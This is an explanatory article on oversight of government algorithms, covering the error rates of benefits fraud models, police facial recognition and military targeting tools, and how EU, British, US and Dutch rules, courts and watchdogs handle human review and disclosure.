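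Accounts of past accidents describe operators both rejecting automated systems' output and relying on it. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

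### Can human review make things worse?

Even at the worst detection rate in the table above, human review reduces wrong actions from 990 to 733. On this arithmetic alone, agencies should always add a human check if they can afford one and reviewers do not reject too many correct flags.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 40 such policies and found that they rely on people to provide oversight that the evidence suggests they cannot provide. He argues that the policies can therefore do harm by giving a false sense of security, legitimising flawed tools that an agency might otherwise have had to fix or abandon, and letting vendors and agencies shift the blame for errors to the person who signed off.

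The opening example shows how this could happen. The tool wrongly flags 990 people at its middle setting and 4,950 at its loose setting. Suppose an agency chooses the loose setting because it believes reviewers will catch 90% of the errors, leaving 495. If they catch only 60%, the agency acts wrongly against 1,980 people, twice as many as it would at the middle setting with no reviewers. British police officials defended a loose setting on similar grounds, until inspectors found that some investigators did not know they had to check the results.

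Green proposes that before an agency adopts a tool, it should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the case. He does not conclude that agencies should remove human reviewers, and American policy still relies on them. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in current rules for government AI, from the White House's national framework to new state laws.

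A test with 100 planted errors might take a team only a few days, which weakens the objection that Green's proposal would delay useful tools while agencies ran experiments. The test would also measure the detection rate on which the agency's defence depends. In the example, the loose setting with review leads to no more wrong actions than the middle setting without review only if reviewers catch at least 80% of the errors. Of the detection rates in the table, only the passport officers' 86% is high enough, and they were comparing one photograph with a person standing in front of them.

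## What must be recorded, and who can check it?

To check an agency's claim that its reviewers catch most errors, an outsider needs to know how often the software is wrong, who chose the setting and when it last changed. Someone also needs the power to order a change if these facts reveal a problem. The table shows how the main rules dealt with these points in December 2026.

| Rules | Must the error rate be published? | Must whoever set it be named? | Must changes be recorded? | Can an outsider force a change? |
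|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, benefits | Maker's test figures, from December 2027 | No | Maker's changes | Yes, a regulator |
| EU AI Act, police | No | No | Maker's changes | Yes, a regulator |
| British transparency standard | Requested, but departments can withhold it | By job title | Guidance asks for updates | No |
| British live facial recognition guidance | No | Only in the force's own records | Yes, inside the force | A court or regulator, on limited grounds |
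| US federal AI guidance | No | No | Waivers | Only within the executive branch |
| Dutch algorithm register | No, and entries are voluntary | No | No | No |
| Military declarations | No | No | For the armed forces' own staff | No |

None of these rules makes an agency publish the share of its own flags that turn out to be wrong.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, which include most police uses of facial recognition and systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for benefits. A model that picks claimants for fraud checks probably belongs in the second group, since its flags can lead an authority to cut or reclaim a benefit. An agency could argue that the model only selects files for review and that officials judge eligibility.

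The Act sets no maximum error rate. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its maker must state that level and the accuracy metric in the instructions for use. For benefits systems, the maker must also put the instructions in a public EU database. This is the closest any rule in the table comes to requiring publication of an error rate.

But the published figure comes from the maker's own tests, using a measure the maker chose, so it may be as uninformative as "90% accurate" was in the opening example. The database entry also won't change if an agency lowers the threshold or uses the tool on a population with a lower base rate. An agency that builds its own model, as the French family benefits fund did, counts as the maker and has to publish its own test results, but those still don't show what happened to claimants.

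Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe who the system may harm, how humans will oversee it and what the public body will do if something goes wrong. The body sends the results to a regulator and, outside policing and border control, publishes a summary. The Act doesn't require an estimate of how many people the system will wrongly flag.

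The EU AI Act's rule on human review is strictest for facial identification. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although governments can exempt police and border authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate. The system must log each search, the database searched, the matches and the people who checked them. The log would not necessarily identify the person who set the threshold for a match. Logs must be kept for at least six months, which is short given that Michigan reviewed its computer's fraud findings up to three years after they were made.

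Police systems go into a non-public part of the database, which only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. Even there, the entry leaves out the instructions for use and the summary of the impact assessment. Regulators, unlike journalists, can demand the documents directly.

For live facial recognition, the Act mainly controls the purpose of a search. It largely prohibits police from using the technology in public spaces (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). Exceptions, such as looking for a kidnapping victim or a suspect in a serious crime, need approval from a court or an independent authority. In Britain, a police superintendent can approve a search. However, a judge who approves a search in the EU does not have to ask how often the software is wrong.

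Under the EU AI Act, outside regulators can order a maker or an agency to correct a high-risk system or stop using it, and people affected can complain to them. Regulators can't use this power yet, because in 2026 the EU postponed the main high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

Two exclusions matter more than the delay. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt, Michigan's fraud system and HMRC's travel data match would probably all have fallen outside this definition, though they produced some of the largest known errors in benefits. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A tool like Lavender would have to meet the Act's standards only if someone also used it for another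 purpose, such as policing.

### Registers and inventories

British ministers introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 as a voluntary way for departments to describe their software. They made it mandatory for central government in 2024, through guidance rather than statute. Police forces don't have to follow it. Trendall counted 125 published records by April 2026, all but nine of them from 2025 or later.

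The template has fields for the senior official responsible and the model's performance. A department can leave fields blank on the same grounds it could use to refuse a freedom of information request. In its record for the Universal Credit advances model, the Department for Work and Pensions withheld details from 17 fields, including how much data the model uses and who else receives it.

Someone who is refused information under the Freedom of Information Act can complain to the Information Commissioner, but they have no equivalent route when a department leaves a field blank in a transparency record. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments therefore risk "marking their own homework". People can formally request the missing information and appeal if the department refuses, but this is slow. The Public Law Project obtained the model's first fairness analysis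 through such a request. A standard meant to make disclosure routine is not working well if people have to request each item separately.

The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. It covers fixed rules as well as machine learning, so it can include systems that the AI Act leaves out. Entries typically explain what an algorithm is for, what data it uses and what humans do with the result. They don't have to give an error rate, and no law has required agencies to register their algorithms.

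A register also depends on the agency understanding its own system. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national auditor, examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The police had not checked their crime prediction system for bias, so an honest register entry could not have told the public whether it was biased.

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets minimum practices for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems under realistic conditions before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. The memorandum sets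 no maximum error rate, so an agency could find in testing that half of a tool's flags are wrong and decide that this is acceptable.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. This rule is useful because it records when and why an agency relaxed a safeguard. British police had no equivalent public record when they reversed the stricter threshold for their national photo database. But an agency can lower a threshold without a waiver, and the grounds for a waiver include the same complaint the British forces made, that a safeguard impedes operations.

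The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, which include most military targeting software. It also doesn't bind state and local governments, which run most American policing and unemployment benefits. It wouldn't cover Michigan's fraud system, Detroit's facial recognition searches or ShotSpotter.

Federal agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI. For high-impact systems, the entries mostly record whether the agency has done a test or an assessment, not what it found. The January 2026 inventory revealed who made ICE's face-scanning app. It also showed that ICE classed the app as high-impact but had not completed an impact assessment more than six months after officers began using it. The deadline was still about two months away, so ICE could use the app on the street before completing the assessment without breaking the rule.

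### What British courts have required

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal gave an important British ruling on error rates when it upheld a challenge by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. It held that officers had too much freedom to decide where to put the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist. It also found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes.

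The force had never checked, either itself or through an independent test, whether the software had an unacceptable bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that neither the secrecy nor the presence of a human operator released the force from its duty. The breach was the failure to check, so nobody had to prove that the software was biased.

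The ruling probably did more than any transparency rule to make error rates public. The National Physical Laboratory's tests for the London and South Wales forces supplied the kind of evidence the court had found missing. However, the duty is to investigate bias and take it into account, so a force that finds a difference between groups can accept it and still comply.

The equality duty applies to benefits agencies too. According to Trendall, Amnesty International told MPs that the Department for Work and Pensions may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and then treated this as an excuse. The Bridges ruling partly supports that complaint, because a public body that can't tell whether its system discriminates has to take reasonable steps to find out. It is harder to say which steps are reasonable when claimants can choose not to state their race.

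The next big case began on 23 February 2024, when cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on a Metropolitan Police watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). Big Brother Watch, whose director Silkie Carlo brought the case with him, says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes even though he showed several identity documents.

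Laboratory tests may understate the risk of a false alert for someone in Thompson's position, because few of the custody photographs they use are likely to show a volunteer's close relatives. A man whose brother is on the list can set off a false alert each time he passes a camera. Thompson told the court he feared it would happen again.

On 21 April 2026, the High Court ruled against Thompson and Carlo in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). It held that the Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024 limited officers' discretion enough, through defined reasons for deployment, rules for watchlists and approval by senior officers.

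The judges did not decide whether the error rate was acceptable, because nobody asked them to. The claimants argued only that the policy gave officers too much discretion over where, why and for whom to look. They did not argue that it was disproportionate or breached the equality duty. The court refused to admit an expert's reports on the reach and effectiveness of the cameras because they were not relevant to the legal question. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

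The claimants argued that "operational experience" was too vague a basis for choosing crime hotspots. The court answered that the phrase meant the force's collective, evidence-based experience, used alongside crime data, and not an officer's hunch. The College of Policing uses the same phrase to justify its limit of one false alert per 1,000 people. In a later case about thresholds, a force could cite the judgment to defend that limit, but the policy before the court had written criteria and crime data behind it, and the College has published no data to support its figure.

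The case was lost, but while it was under way the force reviewed its policy and stopped putting some broad groups on watchlists, including victims and "associates" of other people listed, according to Big Brother Watch. A shorter watchlist means fewer false alerts. The force also paid Thompson a settlement. He said he would seek to appeal the judgment. The head of the force called it "a significant and important victory for public safety" in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

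### Could a new watchdog set the threshold?

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has looked more closely at police facial recognition than any other outside body. It can issue enforcement notices and fines, but has relied mainly on audits and recommendations. Its first audit of police use, in August 2025, covered the South Wales and Gwent forces. The regulator agreed the scope with both forces beforehand and published only a summary, as Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reported.

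By August 2026 the regulator had audited five forces, and it turned to the Metropolitan Police that November. Muncaster reports that the five forces complied better with the law on live cameras than on searches of stored photographs. The regulator told them to check that their systems were accurate and to reduce the risk of bias, but it did not tell them which threshold to use. When Essex Police resumed deployments after its own audit, it kept the threshold it had chosen in 2024.

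The regulator's dealings with the police are only partly public. When someone requested a year of its correspondence with the Metropolitan Police about facial recognition, the ICO withheld part of the material (*IC-493226-Q1V1*, 2026).

Biometric Update reported that Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, used Selman's phrase about homework to describe how police in England and Wales arrive at their accuracy claims. The government's answer is a new law. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced that an independent watchdog would oversee police use of the technology. Police technology would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. If a force seriously broke the rules, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology.

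It is unclear whether the watchdog could set a threshold. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) said that Parliament, ministers, independent bodies and the police should share the burden of "threshold setting". In context, that seems to mean deciding how serious a crime must be to justify a search, not choosing the similarity score at which software reports a match. The consultation also proposed that the watchdog might set standards to assure "the scientific validity of the technology", which could include a maximum false alert rate.

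The later documents leave the standards mainly with ministers. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) gives the new watchdog powers to "monitor compliance and enforce standards", but the government will write the code of practice that contains the standards, after consulting the watchdog. Any binding threshold or error limit would therefore most likely appear in a ministerial code.

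The Forensic Science Regulator is a precedent for a stronger technical regulator. It sets quality standards for forensic work such as DNA analysis, and can issue a compliance notice if a police force's work puts the justice system at substantial risk. The new body is likely to take over that role. But police treat a face match as intelligence rather than evidence, and the Home Office said it did not necessarily intend to regulate every biometric tool as strictly as forensic science. This distinction is convenient for the police, because an unreliable match can lead to an arrest long before anyone offers it as evidence.

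William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked who would decide whether a use was effective and acceptable, and how national standards would emerge. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asked whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. As of 17 November, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the law, before Parliament.

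The law's effect will depend on the code's limit on false alerts and on whether forces must report changes to their thresholds. If the code adopts the College's loose limit, forces will have little to change. The watchdog can object to a looser threshold only if it knows about it, and the Home Office announcement doesn't mention a duty to report changes. Without one, the watchdog could learn of a problem as late as the Information Commissioner did with the national database. The law also won't cover benefits fraud models unless they use biometrics or similar technology.

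### What states have promised about military AI

International commitments on military AI are much weaker. More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration that the United States launched in 2023. They promise to test military AI for its intended uses, train personnel not to rely on it too much, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications. They also promise to let their own defence staff audit their methods and documents. This could help an inspector inside the ministry, but the declaration gives no access to foreign governments, courts or the families of people killed.

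A separate series of summits has produced similar texts. About 60 states backed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. The declaration encourages states to test systems and to share information about national oversight, within the limits of national security.

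In a non-binding resolution in December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed by 159 votes to 2 that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from design to use, and asked states for their views. None of these texts calls for states to disclose an error rate, or even to confirm that they have measured one. States that must review new weapons under Article 36 do not have to publish the reviews. The United States could therefore keep its findings on the Minab school strike secret without breaking any of these promises.

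As a modest first step, states could say whether they measure what share of their targets are wrong, without giving the figure. This would reveal almost nothing to an enemy, but a state that had promised rigorous tests would find it awkward to admit that it doesn't measure this.

### How the figures became public

Since the rules require so little, most of the error rates known today became public in other ways.

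| Figure | In wide use from | Figure public in | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, 10% of selections wrong | 2023 | 2024 | Officers spoke anonymously to journalists |
| Maven, about 60% of objects identified correctly | 2017 | 2024 | A news agency published Pentagon data |
| Michigan, 93% of the computer's fraud findings reversed | 2013 | 2016 | State review after a lawsuit and pressure from a congressman |
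| British child benefit, 59% of suspensions wrong | 2025 | 2026 | National auditors |
| Universal Credit advances, flags right 2.9 times as often as a comparison sample | 2021 | 2025 | Department published it after pressure from MPs |
| Police National Database, false positives by race and sex | 2014 | 2025 | Home Office published a laboratory test |
| ShotSpotter in New York, 13% of alerts confirmed | 2015 | 2024 | City's elected auditor |

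The median delay was four years. This understates the agencies' delay, because the table can't include systems whose error rates have never become public.

Auditors produced the most useful numbers because they can open case files, count the people wrongly flagged and state what total the error rate is based on. But they examine only a few subjects a year, usually after the harm has occurred. Most can only recommend changes, which an agency can reject.

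The leak about Lavender came comparatively quickly, after about six months. It is also the hardest account to check, because the army can deny it without releasing its own figures.

Information requests have a different weakness because they can produce only documents that already exist. A department that has never measured what share of its flags are wrong has no figure to release. The documents may also be old, as the French family benefits fund's code was by the time campaigners published it.

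Lawsuits can compel an agency to produce records and, if it loses, to change its practices. A lawsuit led to the release of the 2017 American strike rules, and a criminal trial revealed that a sales department had written ShotSpotter's accuracy guarantee. But a court examines only what the legal question requires, as Thompson's case shows. Settlements can also end a case before the facts are known. The first Robodebt settlement, for example, came two years before the Royal Commission's report.

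### Does disclosure help fraudsters and enemies?

Officials' main argument for secrecy is that disclosure would show people how to cheat the software. The Department for Work and Pensions used this argument when it withheld the 17 fields, citing an exemption for information that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. This is true of some kinds of information. If fraudsters learned that a model looks for recently opened bank accounts, they would use older ones, and the model would catch fewer fraudsters while flagging just as many honest people.

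A threshold is much less useful to them. Knowing that a model flags scores above 0.7 doesn't help a person who can't calculate their own score. A wanted man can wear a mask, but he can't adjust his face precisely enough to score 0.63 instead of 0.64. British police forces seem to agree, since they publish the thresholds for their live facial recognition cameras. The Home Office refused to disclose the threshold for searching custody photographs, though it seems unlikely to help a criminal any more than the published ones do.

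Whether to publish the number of flags is harder to decide. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. If it disclosed that the model had flagged, say, 14,000 requests, a fraudster would learn that the chance of a flag was roughly 1 in 100 and might find that encouraging. This is a real drawback, but governments accept it elsewhere. The US tax authority publishes the share of returns it audits, and the British department has disclosed how many Universal Credit claims its staff review each year. The department could also publish the share of flags that were wrong without the total, which would not reveal the odds of a check.

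Armies have a stronger case for secrecy because their opponents are organised and adapt quickly. An enemy who knew that Maven often failed in bad weather would move vehicles in the rain. Publishing a civilian casualty limit could be worse, since fighters who knew that the limit was five might keep six civilians close by. Publishing the share of misidentified targets would not help an enemy in this way. A militant who learns that one name in ten is wrong still doesn't know whether his own name is on the list, or how to get it removed. The figure would be useful in propaganda and in court, which may explain some of the reluctance to publish it but doesn't make it a military secret worth protecting on security grounds.

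Some figures may have to stay secret for a time, but an inspector with security clearance can examine them in private, as the watchdog for EU citizens' rights did with the advances model. The public then has to trust the inspector, who has to trust the agency's documents. In Robodebt, officials misled the ombudsman. Inspectors are harder to mislead if the law lets them choose a random sample of cases and check for themselves how many of the flags were wrong.
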